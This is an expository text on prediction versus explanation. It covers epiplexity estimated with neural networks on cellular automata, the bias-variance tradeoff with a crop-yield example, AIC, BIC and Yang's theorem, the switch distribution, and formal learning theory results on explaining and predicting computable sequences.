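A two-part code with a time limit describes data using the program that minimizes program length plus log loss, among programs that run within the limit. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the log loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure that an observer with that time limit can extract, and the entropy measures what still looks random to that observer. For the output of a secure pseudorandom generator with an unknown seed,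 the entropy is provably almost as large as the whole output, and the epiplexity is provably close to a small constant.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from the course of training. In the simpler method, they plot the network's loss on new data as it learns and measure the area between this curve and the final loss. The area is small if the data are random, because the loss never falls, and also if they are very simple, because the loss falls almost at once. A large area means that the network kept learning regularities for a long time. This method is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee a bound. A second method gives an explicit code for the network but typically takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simpler method's estimate is usually several times larger than the second's.

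Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. The models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. With rule 15 they soon predicted perfectly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30 they made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short to describe, but they produce very different amounts of learnable structure.

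The same measure gives plausible results for other data. In training runs with equal computation, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games, and small images had the least. More than 99% of the information in the images, such as exact pixel values, was random to the models. Chess models that saw the final position first and then had to predict the moves extracted more structure than those that saw the moves first. After further training, they were also better at judging which side had the advantage, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

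Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, regardless of what the structure is about, so it may be irrelevant to a particular task. It is also hard to use as a training goal. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that both ways of estimating it take too much computation to provide a training signal, and proposes a formula as a substitute.

A second experiment with rule 54 shows why more epiplexity need not mean a better explanation. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out the rows in between. With little computation, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as computation increased. Finzi and colleagues think these models were learning about patterns that move along the row and what happens when the patterns collide. Above a certain amount of computation, the models that wrote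 out the steps suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the 8-bit rule one step at a time. If so, they had found the rule that produces the rows, despite their lower epiplexity, while the direct models had found a longer description that an observer with less computation could use.

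## When does a false model predict better than the true one?

In the experiments with rule 54, the models that had learned a longer description did better while computation was scarce. A false description can also be more useful than a true one when data are scarce. A statistician who knows the right form of an equation but has only 50 observations may predict better with an equation that leaves out a relevant term.

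In statistics, a model is usually a family of hypotheses, such as all straight lines, and the researcher uses data to estimate which member to use. The "true model" is the family that contains the process that generated the data. Someone who knew the right member of that family could not predict better on average with any other hypothesis. The true model can predict worse than a false one only because researchers have to estimate its parameters, and their estimates contain errors.

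### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose that an outcome y equals f(x) plus random noise, which averages zero and has variance σ². A researcher uses n observations to produce an estimate g(x) of f(x). A different sample would have led to a different estimate, so let m(x) be the average of g(x) over all the samples that the researcher could have drawn. The error on a new observation then has three parts:

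y − g(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − g(x)]

To get the expected squared error, square the right-hand side and average over the possible samples and the noise in the new observation. The first and third parts each average zero and are independent of each other, and the second part is a constant, so the products of different parts average zero. This leaves

expected squared error = σ² + [f(x) − m(x)]² + variance of g(x)

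The first term is the noise, which no method can remove. The second is the squared bias, which measures how far the estimates are from the truth on average. The third is the variance, which measures how much the estimates differ from sample to sample.

Suppose the true value is 10, and the estimates average 9 with a standard deviation of 2. The squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4, so the expected squared error is 5 plus the variance of the noise. Always answering 8 would predict better, because it has a squared bias of 4 and no variance.

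The forecasting game uses log loss rather than squared error, but if the noise is normally distributed with a known variance, any increase in expected squared error raises expected log loss in proportion.

### A predictor worth leaving out

Suppose a crop's yield depends strongly on rainfall and weakly on a trace mineral in the soil. Rainfall and the mineral are uncorrelated, and each is standardized to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The noise also has a variance of 1. Each extra unit of the mineral raises the yield by 0.1.

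A researcher who leaves out the mineral makes an error of 0.1 times the field's mineral level. The average square of this error is 0.1² = 0.01, which is the cost in bias. A researcher who keeps the mineral has to estimate its coefficient, and with n observations the estimate has a variance of 1/n. This adds 1/n to the average squared error. Both researchers also have to estimate the coefficient for rainfall, which adds another 1/n. The total errors are therefore

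true model: 1 + 2/n

false model: 1 + 0.01 + 1/n

These formulas are exact if the new fields have the same rainfall and mineral levels as the old ones, and nearly exact for similar fields.

| Observations | Error with the mineral | Error without the mineral |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.080 | 1.050 |
| 50 | 1.040 | 1.030 |
| 100 | 1.020 | 1.020 |
| 400 | 1.005 | 1.0125 |
| 1,000 | 1.002 | 1.011 |

The false model predicts better until n reaches 100. At that point the standard error of the mineral's coefficient is 0.1, so the estimate is typically wrong by about as much as the coefficient itself.

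The researcher could also keep the mineral but reduce its estimated coefficient. With 100 observations, halving the estimate gives a squared bias of 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0025. Their sum, 0.005, is half the error added by either leaving the mineral out or using the full estimate. The best reduction depends on the unknown true coefficient, so statisticians choose it from the data, for example with ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero.

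According to Shmueli, leaving a predictor out of the true model is more likely to improve prediction when the data are noisy, the predictor's coefficient is small, it is highly correlated with the other predictors, or the sample is small or covers a narrow range of the predictor. In the crop example, doubling the standard deviation of the noise moves the crossover from 100 observations to 400. Halving the mineral's coefficient or the spread of mineral levels has the same effect. A correlation of 0.8 between rainfall and the mineral moves the crossover to 278, because the rainfall coefficient then picks up part of the mineral's effect and the data contain less information about the mineral's separate effect.

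A model that predicts better than another is therefore not necessarily truer. The false model would also mislead a farmer deciding whether to add the mineral, since it implies that the mineral does nothing. With 50 observations, the true model's estimate of the effect is too uncertain to help much either, but the researcher can report it with its margin of error.

### How the goal changes a study

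Shmueli finds that the choice between explanation and prediction matters at every step of a study, from data collection to the final report. Researchers who want to explain usually prefer experimental data to observational data. For prediction, experimental data may be too clean, because the forecasts must work under ordinary conditions. Prediction also tends to need more data, since the researcher often has to use the data to learn the form of the equation and set some aside for testing.

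Prediction and explanation call for different treatment of missing values. Adding a variable that records whether a value is missing can produce excellent predictions, though statisticians consider it unsatisfactory for explanation. For example, if a company leaves certain items out of its financial statements, the omission may help predict fraud.

An explanatory researcher chooses variables based on a theory about causes, while a forecaster needs variables that are closely associated with the outcome and available when the forecast is made. The barrel in which a wine aged may help explain its quality, but a forecaster can't use it to predict the quality while the grapes are still on the vine. Today's oil price may help explain today's air fares, but a forecast of next month's fares can't use next month's oil price unless someone forecasts that too.

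Shmueli compares explanation and prediction in research on online auctions. Lucking-Reiley and colleagues (2007) used 461 eBay coin auctions to find out what determines the final price. They left out the number of bids, although it probably affects the price, because it depends on the bidders' own choices and would have distorted the other estimates. Someone forecasting the price before the auction starts also leaves it out, but only because it isn't known yet. Halfway through the auction, the number of bids so far is a useful predictor.

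Explanation and prediction also call for different methods. An explanatory researcher needs an equation whose terms correspond to parts of the theory, which is why regression is so popular. A forecaster can use a neural network or average the forecasts of many models, even if nobody can interpret the result. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its predictions of customers' ratings. The winners blended many models. One of the teams behind the winning entry had found that knowing which films a customer had rated improved its predictions, whatever the ratings were. Data on actors and directors did not improve its best models, although anyone trying to explain people's taste in films would need them.

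Strong correlation between predictors makes their separate coefficients uncertain, which is a serious problem for explanation but does little harm to forecasts as long as the correlation persists in the new data. Explanatory researchers validate a model by checking that it represents the theory and fits the data, while forecasters check it on data that weren't used to build it. Explanatory researchers may also keep a variable because the theory requires it, even if its coefficient isn't statistically significant, as medical researchers often do with smoking. Forecasters may drop a variable with a small coefficient even if it is significant.

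Shmueli recommends that researchers report both how well a model explains and how well it predicts. If a purely predictive method forecasts much better than the best explanatory model, there is probably something left to explain. She adds that a small gap may mean that further research can improve understanding only slightly. This second inference is weaker, because both methods may omit the same factor, and a false explanation can predict well.

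### Two rules for choosing a model

In the crop example, the researcher would need to know the mineral's true coefficient to work out whether to leave it out. Researchers instead use rules that need only the data. Both of the standard ones start with the likelihood L, which is the probability that the model gives to the data when its parameters fit them as well as possible. A bigger model that contains a smaller one always fits at least as well, so each rule adds a penalty for the number of parameters K:

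AIC = 2K − 2 ln L

BIC = K ln n − 2 ln L

Hirotugu Akaike introduced the Akaike information criterion (AIC) in 1973, and Gideon Schwarz introduced the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) in 1978. With either criterion, the researcher chooses the model with the lower score.

AIC estimates how well the fitted model will predict new data. In large samples, fitting a useless parameter, whose true value is zero, raises 2 ln L by 1 on average, because the parameter fits some of the noise. On a new sample of the same size, the fitted value lowers 2 ln L by 1 on average. The fit therefore overstates the model's accuracy by 2 for each parameter, and the penalty corrects for this.

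BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to all the data, averaged over its parameter values with the prior as weights. With n observations, only values of each parameter within a range proportional to 1/√n still fit well, so the prior probability of that range is also proportional to 1/√n. Minus twice the natural logarithm of 1/√n is ln n, which is BIC's penalty for each parameter. Minimum description length uses the same penalty in different units.

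BIC has the heavier penalty once there are at least eight observations, since ln 8 is just over 2. The difference matters most when a parameter is superfluous. In large samples, the gain in 2 ln L from such a parameter behaves like the square of a standard normal variable. It exceeds 2 about 16% of the time, so a researcher who uses AIC keeps the parameter that often, however large the sample is. With BIC and 1,000 observations, the gain has to exceed 6.9, which happens 0.9% of the time. With a million observations, it has to exceed 13.8, which happens 0.02% of the time.

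In *The AIC-BIC dilemma*, Song (2020) generated data from a cubic equation and used AIC and BIC to choose among polynomials of degree one to five. In 1,000 simulations with ten observations each, both rules picked the cubic only about half the time. With 50 observations, AIC picked it in 74.9% of the simulations and BIC in 92.1%. With 1,000 observations, the figures were 77.5% and 98.5%. More data would barely improve AIC's figure, because even in large samples it leaves out both superfluous terms, the fourth and fifth powers, only about 79% of the time.

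BIC is more likely to choose the true model in such cases, but it may still leave out small effects when including them would improve predictions. On average, including the mineral raises 2 ln L by about 1 + 0.01n. This increase reaches AIC's penalty of 2 at n = 100, where the larger model starts to predict better, but doesn't reach BIC's penalty until n is about 530. With 300 observations, including the mineral would improve the forecasts, but AIC includes it 63% of the time and BIC 26%.

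Many researchers use neither rule and instead keep a parameter if it is significant at the 5% level. For a single parameter in a large sample, this amounts to a fixed penalty of 3.84. Yang (2006) found that the 5% test performs poorly when the aim is to estimate or predict the outcome at a new point.

### Simplicity as a means to accuracy

The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in a 1994 paper that Akaike's result gives a reason to prefer simple theories even if nature isn't simple. They measured simplicity by the number of adjustable parameters, with fewer parameters making a theory simpler. A family of models with many parameters can fit the noise in old data, which makes its predictions less accurate. Simplicity is therefore a means to accurate prediction and doesn't need a separate justification.

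They extended this to unified theories. Ptolemy's astronomy uses a separate circle for each planet to reproduce an effect that Copernicus attributed to the motion of the earth. A single motion for all the planets leaves fewer numbers to adjust. If they are right, a forecaster has a reason to favor the kind of unification that Kitcher considered the essence of explanation.

According to this argument, the value of simplicity depends on the amount of data. AIC's penalty stays at 2 per parameter while the improvement in fit from a real effect grows with the sample, so a forecaster should accept more complicated models as data accumulate. The argument also applies to new data from the same source as the old data, so a simple curve that fits well between 0 and 10 may predict badly at 50.

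Someone could also try to avoid AIC's penalty by fitting a tenth-degree polynomial and then declaring the resulting curve to be a family of one, with no adjustable parameters. But AIC's estimate of accuracy is right on average only for families that the researcher chose without looking at the data, just as a short code is evidence of a pattern only if the sender chose the code beforehand. A less obvious version of this mistake is common. Shmueli cites the statistician Richard Berk's warning about researchers who try many settings and compute AIC for each, because the penalty doesn't account for the earlier attempts.

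Sober later wrote that AIC and BIC estimate different things, so which is better depends on what one wants to estimate. Sober is right about what they estimate, but a researcher might still hope for one rule that finds the true model and also predicts as well as possible.

### Yang's theorem

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no model selection rule can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. A rule is consistent if, whenever one of the candidate models is true, the probability of choosing it approaches 1 as the sample size n grows. BIC is consistent under standard conditions and AIC isn't. A rule is minimax-rate optimal if its largest prediction error over all possible values of the unknown coefficients, excluding noise, shrinks at the fastest possible rate. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, that rate is 1/n, and AIC achieves it.

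Yang's proof assumes normal noise and requires three things of the candidates:

- There are two linear models, one of which contains the other.
- The larger model includes an effect that is uncorrelated with everything in the smaller one at the observed points, and whose average square there neither vanishes nor grows without limit.
- At least one function in the smaller model belongs to no other candidate, except candidates that contain the whole smaller model.

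A choice between rainfall alone and rainfall with the mineral meets all three. Yang showed that when all three hold, the worst-case error of any consistent rule can't shrink as fast as 1/n.

This is because a consistent rule has to become stricter as data accumulate. If the mineral has no effect, its estimated coefficient will still be more than 1.4 standard errors from zero about 16% of the time. A rule with that threshold would wrongly include the mineral at the same rate however large n became. For the error rate to approach zero, the threshold must rise without limit as n grows. BIC's threshold is the square root of ln n, which is 2.6 standard errors for 1,000 observations, 3.7 for a million and 5.3 for a trillion.

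If the true coefficient is half of what BIC requires, the researcher will almost certainly leave the mineral out, and the resulting error is the square of the coefficient. This error is 1.7/n for 1,000 observations, 3.5/n for a million and 6.9/n for a trillion. Estimating the coefficient would have given an error of only 1/n each time. AIC always requires the same number of standard errors, so its worst-case error stays within a fixed multiple of 1/n.

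The coefficient in this argument shrinks as the sample grows. If the coefficient is fixed, however small, BIC will eventually include the mineral and then predict about as well as if the researcher had known the right model. Yang's theorem therefore matters most to a researcher with a fixed sample who suspects that many effects are close to the smallest size detectable with it. If every effect is either large or exactly zero, BIC's strictness does little harm.

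Yang (2008) points out in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination* that the theorem still applies when a forecaster averages the models instead of choosing one. He also shows that if the probability q of wrongly choosing the larger model falls towards zero, the worst-case error is at least of the order of −ln(q)/n. So the faster a rule stops including superfluous effects, the worse its predictions can be when the effects are real but small.

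### Good forecasts so far and a good next forecast

The claim that BIC is worse for prediction seems odd, because BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each observation when predicting it from the earlier ones.

One model of a coin treats every chance of heads, θ, from 0 to 1 as equally probable at first. After three heads, its marginal likelihood is the average of θ³ over that range, which is 1/4. Its forecasts for the three tosses follow Laplace's rule and are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and their product is also 1/4. The fair-coin model gives the same tosses a probability of 1/8. Because a model's marginal likelihood is the product of its successive forecasts, a higher marginal likelihood means a lower total log loss. Choosing the model with the highest marginal likelihood therefore selects the one with the best past forecasts, but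 that could still be the wrong model for the next forecast.

The total includes early forecasts, which a model made before it had learned its parameters. In the crop example, after i observations the error in estimating the mineral's coefficient adds about 1/i to the squared error of the next forecast. Over the whole sample these additions sum to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is roughly ln n, the size of BIC's penalty. Only the current addition, about 1/n, affects the next forecast. Between 100 and about 530 observations, the larger model already makes better forecasts but on average still has the worse total. The marginal likelihood correctly measures how well each model has predicted so far, but the model with the better record may not make the better next forecast.

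Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij call this the catch-up phenomenon in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008). They show it with two simple models that predict Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. One uses only the previous character, and the other uses the previous two. The second can learn more about English, but it has many more probabilities to estimate. If a book used 50 different characters, the first model would need a separate forecast for each of the 50 possible previous characters, and the second would need one for each of the 2,500 possible pairs.

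The first model predicted better for about 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. The second model then predicted better, saving about 0.19 bits per character, but didn't make up the difference until about character 310,000. A Bayesian average of the two models gained almost nothing from the second model's better predictions over that stretch, because its weights depend on the models' totals and so it kept following the first model's forecasts.

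This resembles the million-bit handicap that a long hypothesis has in Solomonoff induction, but the cause is different. Here both models can start with equal weight, and the larger one falls behind because it has more to learn.

### Switching models

To remedy this, Van Erven and colleagues add hypotheses about when to change models. One hypothesis uses the first model for 100,000 characters and the second afterwards. Others cover every other switching time and sequences of several switches. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, and the forecaster takes a Bayesian average over all of them. Van Erven and colleagues call the result the switch distribution.

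Adding so many hypotheses increases the forecaster's loss only slightly. With one of the priors that van Erven and colleagues suggest, a change after 100,000 characters has a prior probability of about one in ten billion, which corresponds to 33 bits of loss. Specifying the number of changes and the models to use adds a few more. The forecaster's total loss is therefore at most about 40 bits more than that of the well-timed change, whereas ordinary averaging lost some 40,000 bits more. In the experiment, the switch distribution began to follow the second model almost as soon as that model started predicting better. Computation time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

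Van Erven and colleagues also proved that the switch distribution is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for ordinary Bayesian selection. In some settings it achieves the best possible worst-case rate for prediction. Despite appearances, this does not formally contradict Yang's theorem, since Yang measured errors only at points already observed and defined averaging differently.

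They suspect, without a proof, that the more important difference is the definition of the worst case. They choose the truth once and add up the errors over all rounds, whereas Yang chooses a new worst case for each sample size. In the crop example, any fixed coefficient is hard to detect only for a limited time, so it can add only a limited amount of error to the sum. An opponent who can pick a smaller coefficient whenever the sample grows can keep it hard to detect forever. Real processes don't usually adjust to the size of someone's sample, so the sum is a natural standard for an agent that forecasts continually. A researcher with a single sample may care more about Yang's standard.

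### When every candidate is false

The true model is rarely among those a researcher compares, because most models are deliberate simplifications. Consistency is then not a useful standard, because none of the candidates is the true model. The candidates can still make predictions, and the one that predicts best may change as data accumulate.

Van Erven and colleagues use histograms as an example. A forecaster observes numbers between 0 and 1 whose true distribution is a smooth curve. A histogram divides the range into bins of equal width and gives every number in a bin the same probability density, so it can't match the curve exactly unless the curve is flat. With more bins, the histogram can follow the curve more closely, which reduces bias, but each bin contains fewer observations, which increases variance.

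A good rule is to set the number of bins to about the cube root of the number of observations, so 10 bins for 1,000 observations and 100 for a million. For curves that are not too steep, this rule achieves the best worst-case rate. But if the true distribution is flat, a single bin is right, and the rule keeps adding more as the sample grows. The switch distribution achieves the same rate and also settles on one bin when the distribution is flat. Ordinary Bayesian averaging probably does worse by a factor that grows slowly with the sample size, because it has to catch up each time a larger number of bins becomes best. Van Erven and colleagues have not formally proved that it does worse, but their simulations support the claim.

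BIC can also select the worse predictor when both candidate models are false. If the two fit the data almost equally well however large the sample gets, BIC selects the one with fewer parameters, because its penalty for each parameter grows with the sample. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* describes such pairs of regression models in which the larger one predicts new data better.

These results suggest using AIC when every candidate is false and BIC when one of them is true. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) develops an index for deciding from the data which situation applies, and shows that using it to choose between AIC and BIC can give efficient predictions in both. But Yang has disputed the rule of thumb itself, and the crop example shows one reason to doubt it. The model with rainfall and the mineral is true and has only two coefficients, yet with 300 observations a forecaster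 would predict better using AIC, because BIC usually leaves the mineral out.

When no candidate model is true, the best number of bins rises with the sample size because more data makes it possible to estimate more detail, even if the process stays the same. A forecaster who moves from 10 bins to 100 as the sample grows therefore hasn't discovered that the process has more parts than it seemed to have.

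## Can a learner predict without explaining, or explain without predicting?

More data may improve a learner's forecasts without answering a question about the underlying process. If two explanations lead to exactly the same forecasts, the learner cannot tell which one is correct, however much data it collects.

### Explanations that no data can separate

Newton believed in absolute space and supposed that the centre of the solar system is at rest in it. Suppose instead that the solar system, the stars and the astronomers' instruments all move together through absolute space at a constant 10 kilometres per second. Newton's laws relate forces to accelerations, and adding the same constant velocity to everything changes no acceleration, distance or relative speed. Both versions therefore predict the same positions for Mars in the night sky. Van Fraassen used this case in *The Scientific Image*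 as an example of empirically equivalent theories.

No observation changes the odds between the two versions for the agent in the forecasting game, because both always give it the same probability. If the agent starts at 4 to 1 in favour of rest, it will still be at 4 to 1 after a billion observations. Its forecasts may be as good as possible, since the convergence theorem for Bayesian agents concerns forecasts, not the weights behind them. With Solomonoff's prior, the agent may even hold a strong opinion that no observation supports. If stating the velocity takes 30 extra bits, the moving version starts about a billion to one behind and stays there.

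Modern versions of Newton's theory do without absolute rest, so an agent that can't determine absolute velocity misses no fact, and that velocity never explained anything anyway. But other equivalent explanations disagree about more, such as whether the earth moves. In Tycho Brahe's astronomy the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a motionless earth, which gives the same directions for the planets as Copernicus's theory. An agent that received only those directions could not choose between the two theories. Astronomers were able to choose once their telescopes could detect small yearly shifts in the positions of stars, which the earth's motion explains. So whether two explanations are empirically equivalent depends on what the agent can observe.

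### Three standards for a learner

Formal learning theory sets this difficulty aside by counting any program that produces the right values as an explanation. It studies which sequences a computer could learn to explain and which it could learn to predict. The learner sees the values of a computable function f one by one, f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, without noise or chance. Mark Gold introduced this model in the 1960s, and *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) surveys the results.

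A learner can succeed in three ways:

- **Explanatory learning (EX).** After each value the learner names a program. From some point on it always names the same one, and that program computes f.
- **Behaviourally correct learning (BC).** From some point on, every program the learner names computes f, but it may keep changing from one correct program to another.
- **Next-value learning (NV).** Before each value the learner forecasts it, and it makes only finitely many mistakes. It must give some forecast after any finite list of values, including lists that come from no function it was meant to learn.

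Any single function is trivial to learn, since the learner can have the right program built in. The theory is therefore about classes of functions, and one learner has to succeed on every function in the class. None of the definitions requires the learner to detect when it has succeeded, and an EX learner that has output the same program a million times may still have to change it.

### Functions that describe themselves

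There is a class of functions that a learner can explain but not predict, even though running the program that explains a sequence would seem to be enough to predict it.

Every program is a text, and any text can be read as a number. A function is self-describing if its first value is the number of a program that computes the whole function. For example, if the first value is 57, then program 57 outputs 57 for input 0 and the function's value for every other input. An EX learner for these functions needs only one observation, because it can read the first value, name that program and never change its answer.

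Now take any predictor P that always gives an answer. To defeat it, write a program that does the following:

1. It works out its own number, e, and outputs e as the first value.
2. For every later value, it runs P on the values so far and outputs P's forecast plus 1.

The first step is possible because a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can reconstruct its own text. Since P always returns a prediction, the program computes a value for every input. The first value is the program's own number, so the function is self-describing, but P is wrong about every value after that.

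Suppose P always forecasts that the last value will repeat, and the program built against it has number 57. The sequence is then 57, 58, 59, 60 and so on. A better predictor would detect the counting pattern, but the same construction produces another self-describing function that defeats it too. No predictor that always answers can learn the class of such functions, although explaining any one of them takes one step.

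Putnam's adversary works in much the same way, but here the sequence begins with its own explanation, and the predictor still can't use it.

### Why the predictor can't just run the program

The obvious predictor reads the first value and runs the program with that number to get the next one. It never makes a mistake on a self-describing function. The recipe fails against this predictor because program e would output e and then call the predictor, which would run program e to find its second value. That run would call the predictor again, and so on forever. Program e would never produce a second value, so it would not compute a function in the class.

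But this predictor breaks the rule that NV learners must always answer. If a list begins with the number of a program that never halts, the predictor waits forever. It can't check for this beforehand, because no general method can decide whether a program will halt. Ambainis notes in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* that such programs cause more trouble in this field than programs that output wrong values.

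If the predictor waited for a million steps and then guessed 0, it would always answer, so the recipe would work against it. The program that defeats it has to simulate those million steps before it can output anything, so it is too slow for the predictor to finish running in time. A limit that grows with the length of the list has the same weakness, as long as a computer can calculate the limit.

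The result therefore depends on requiring the predictor to answer on every list. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, describes two weaker standards. Under NV′, due to Jānis Bārzdiņš, the predictor must answer at every step on the functions it is supposed to learn but may hang on others. Under NV″, due to Kārlis Podnieks, it may also fail to answer finitely many times on the functions it learns. Running the first value as a program meets both standards, so under either one the self-describing functions are as easy to predict as to explain.

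Which demand is reasonable depends on how the forecasts are used. In the forecasting game, the agent must commit to a forecast before the next symbol arrives, so an answer that may take arbitrarily long is of little use. A scientist who has no deadline for working out a theory's consequences can accept NV′. The gap also closes if a limit on the programs' running time is known in advance. *Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) points out that a computer can learn to predict all functions that some program computes within a given time or memory limit. The computer tests the programs one after another and stops each run at the limit. Self-describing functions are hard to predict because no computable limit covers all of them.

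### From forecasts to programs

Conversely, any class that a learner can predict under the strict NV standard can also be explained, because any NV predictor can be turned into an EX learner. At the start, and again after each wrong forecast, the learner outputs a program that prints the values seen so far and then continues with the predictor's forecasts, treating each forecast as the next value. It keeps that program as long as the forecasts are correct. An NV predictor eventually stops making mistakes, and the program output after its last mistake computes the whole function. Belot similarly observes that a predictor that eventually gets every next bit of a binary sequence right could, from that point on, have written out the rest of the sequence.

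This proof also shows that an explanation in EX only has to be a correct program, which is less than the name "explanatory" suggests. The learner's program lists the old data and then calls the predictor. It is correct, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who asked why the values are as they are.

A second result supports the same point. Zeugmann and Zilles show that NV learners can predict exactly those classes whose members are all computed by programs on some list of always-halting programs that a computer can generate. A simple method is to use the first program on the list that fits the data so far, moving on when it fails. If the right program is the millionth, this can lead to almost a million mistakes. For sequences of zeros and ones, Bārzdiņš and Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better method, which takes a block of programs at a time and predicts the value given by most of those that still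 fit the data. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining programs in the block. By Zeugmann and Zilles's bound, this method makes at most about 80 mistakes when the right program is the millionth.

The method that commits to one program at every step can thus make thousands of times as many mistakes as the one that takes a vote. One can turn the vote into an EX learner that also rarely changes its hypothesis, but it must then name programs in a general programming language rather than by their place on the list, because a program that carries out a vote may not be on the list.

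### Predicting without settling on a program

Under the weaker NV″ standard, a learner can predict classes that no learner can explain in the EX sense, because NV″ and BC cover the same classes. A BC learner can forecast by running its latest program. Some early forecasts may be wrong or never arrive, but once all its programs are correct, so are all its forecasts. Conversely, an NV″ predictor becomes a BC learner if, after each value, it outputs the program "print the values so far, then follow the predictor". From some point on, all these programs are correct, though each contains a longer list than the one before.

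BC learners can learn more classes of functions than EX learners can. One example is the class of functions whose first value is a program that computes the function with at most one exception, an input where the program gives a wrong value or never halts. A BC learner can output a new program that looks up the inputs seen so far in a table and runs the original program on all others. Once the exceptional input is in the table, every program the learner outputs is correct. But the table keeps growing, so the learner never settles on a single program.

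An EX learner would eventually have to stop correcting the program. If the program hasn't halted on input 40 after a very long run, input 40 may be the exception, or the program may just be slow there. If the learner settles on a correction for input 40 and the program later halts with the right value, the exception may still be at a later input. John Case and Carl Smith proved that no EX learner can overcome this problem for all such functions. The BC learner eventually predicts all of them perfectly, but without ever settling on a final explanation.

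The relations between the standards are then

NV ⊂ NV′ ⊂ EX ⊂ BC = NV″

where ⊂ means that every class learnable by the first standard is learnable by the second, but not the reverse. Zeugmann and Zilles confirm that NV is properly inside EX and EX properly inside BC. Belot gives the order of the three NV standards. The place of NV′ follows from the conversion of forecasts into programs, which works for NV′ predictors too and produces a learner whose programs always agree with the data seen so far. *Inductive Inference*, a collection of proofs that a computer has checked, includes a proof that some EX-learnable classes are beyond every learner of that kind.

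None of these standards makes learning easy in general. Zeugmann and Zilles prove that no BC learner can handle all computable functions. Their proof uses only two simple classes, the self-describing functions and the functions that are 0 from some point on. Each class is easy to learn by itself. For the second, the learner outputs a program that prints the data so far and then zeros forever.

An adversary can defeat a learner for both classes by supplying a first value and then zeros until the learner names a program that outputs 0 next. The learner must eventually name one, since otherwise it would fail on a function that is 0 from then on. The adversary then supplies a nonzero number and returns to zeros. Repeating this forever makes infinitely many of the learner's programs wrong. By Kleene's theorem, the adversary can also arrange for the first value to be a program for the resulting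 sequence, so the learner fails on a self-describing function. Explaining these functions took one step only because the first value was guaranteed to be a correct program.

### A source with two states

In these results, an explanation is any program that gives the right values, but someone who asks what produces a sequence usually wants to know the mechanism. The smallest mechanism that could produce a sequence may be much smaller than the smallest device that predicts it optimally, even when chance is involved and both are easy to describe.

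A hypothetical source has two hidden states, A and B. In state A, it emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. In state B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and moves to A, also with equal probability. An observer sees only the symbols.

After a 0 the source is certainly in A, so the next symbol must be a 1. After that the observer loses track, because the source emits a 1 whether it stays in A or moves to B. Suppose n ones have arrived since the last 0. The source may have stayed in A all along, which has probability 1/2 in each round and so 2^(-n) overall. Or it may have moved to B in any one of the n rounds and emitted ones ever since, and each of these n histories also has probability 2^(-n). State B is therefore n times as probable as A, which gives it a probability of n/(n + 1). Since B emits a 0 half the time,

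chance that the next symbol is 0 = n / (2(n + 1))

| Ones since the last 0 | Chance that the source is in B | Chance of a 0 next | Share of all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 7.8% |
| 10 | 10/11 | 5/11 | 0.3% |

The chance rises towards 1/2 but never reaches it, and it is different for every n. An optimal predictor therefore has to distinguish even a run of 20 ones from a run of 21, so it needs infinitely many memory states, although two states are enough to generate the data.

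Physicists who study such processes call this one the Simple Nonunifilar Source. A model is unifilar if its current state and the symbol it emits always determine its next state. An observer who knows the current state of a unifilar model can therefore keep track of the state as symbols are emitted and use it to predict. *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* (2022) therefore calls unifilar models predictors and the others generators. The smallest unifilar model of a process is called its ε-machine. The ε-machine of the two-state source has infinitely many states, according to *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013). The method in that paper compares unifilar models with one to five states, so it can't find the right structure for this source.

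The difference can be more extreme. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) discusses a source with just three states whose optimal predictor needs uncountably many, which is too many for even an infinite numbered list.

The two-state model can still be used for prediction. Someone who knows it can keep a probability for each hidden state and update both after every symbol, which is how the formula above was derived. *Information Symmetries in Irreversible Processes* (2011) notes that using such models requires a distribution over the states instead of a single state. The predictor must distinguish a large number of situations, but the rule for updating the distribution is short. Its Kolmogorov complexity, which measures size in bits of program, is therefore about as small as the mechanism's.

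A nearly optimal forecaster doesn't need many states either. Suppose a forecaster distinguishes only runs of zero, one, two, and three or more 1s, and gives a 0 a probability of 0.4 after any run of three or more. The best possible forecasts lose an average of 0.678 bits per symbol on this source, and this four-state forecaster loses about 0.0006 bits more. Low log loss is very weak evidence that a forecaster has found the two hidden states, because four states of a quite different sort do almost as well.

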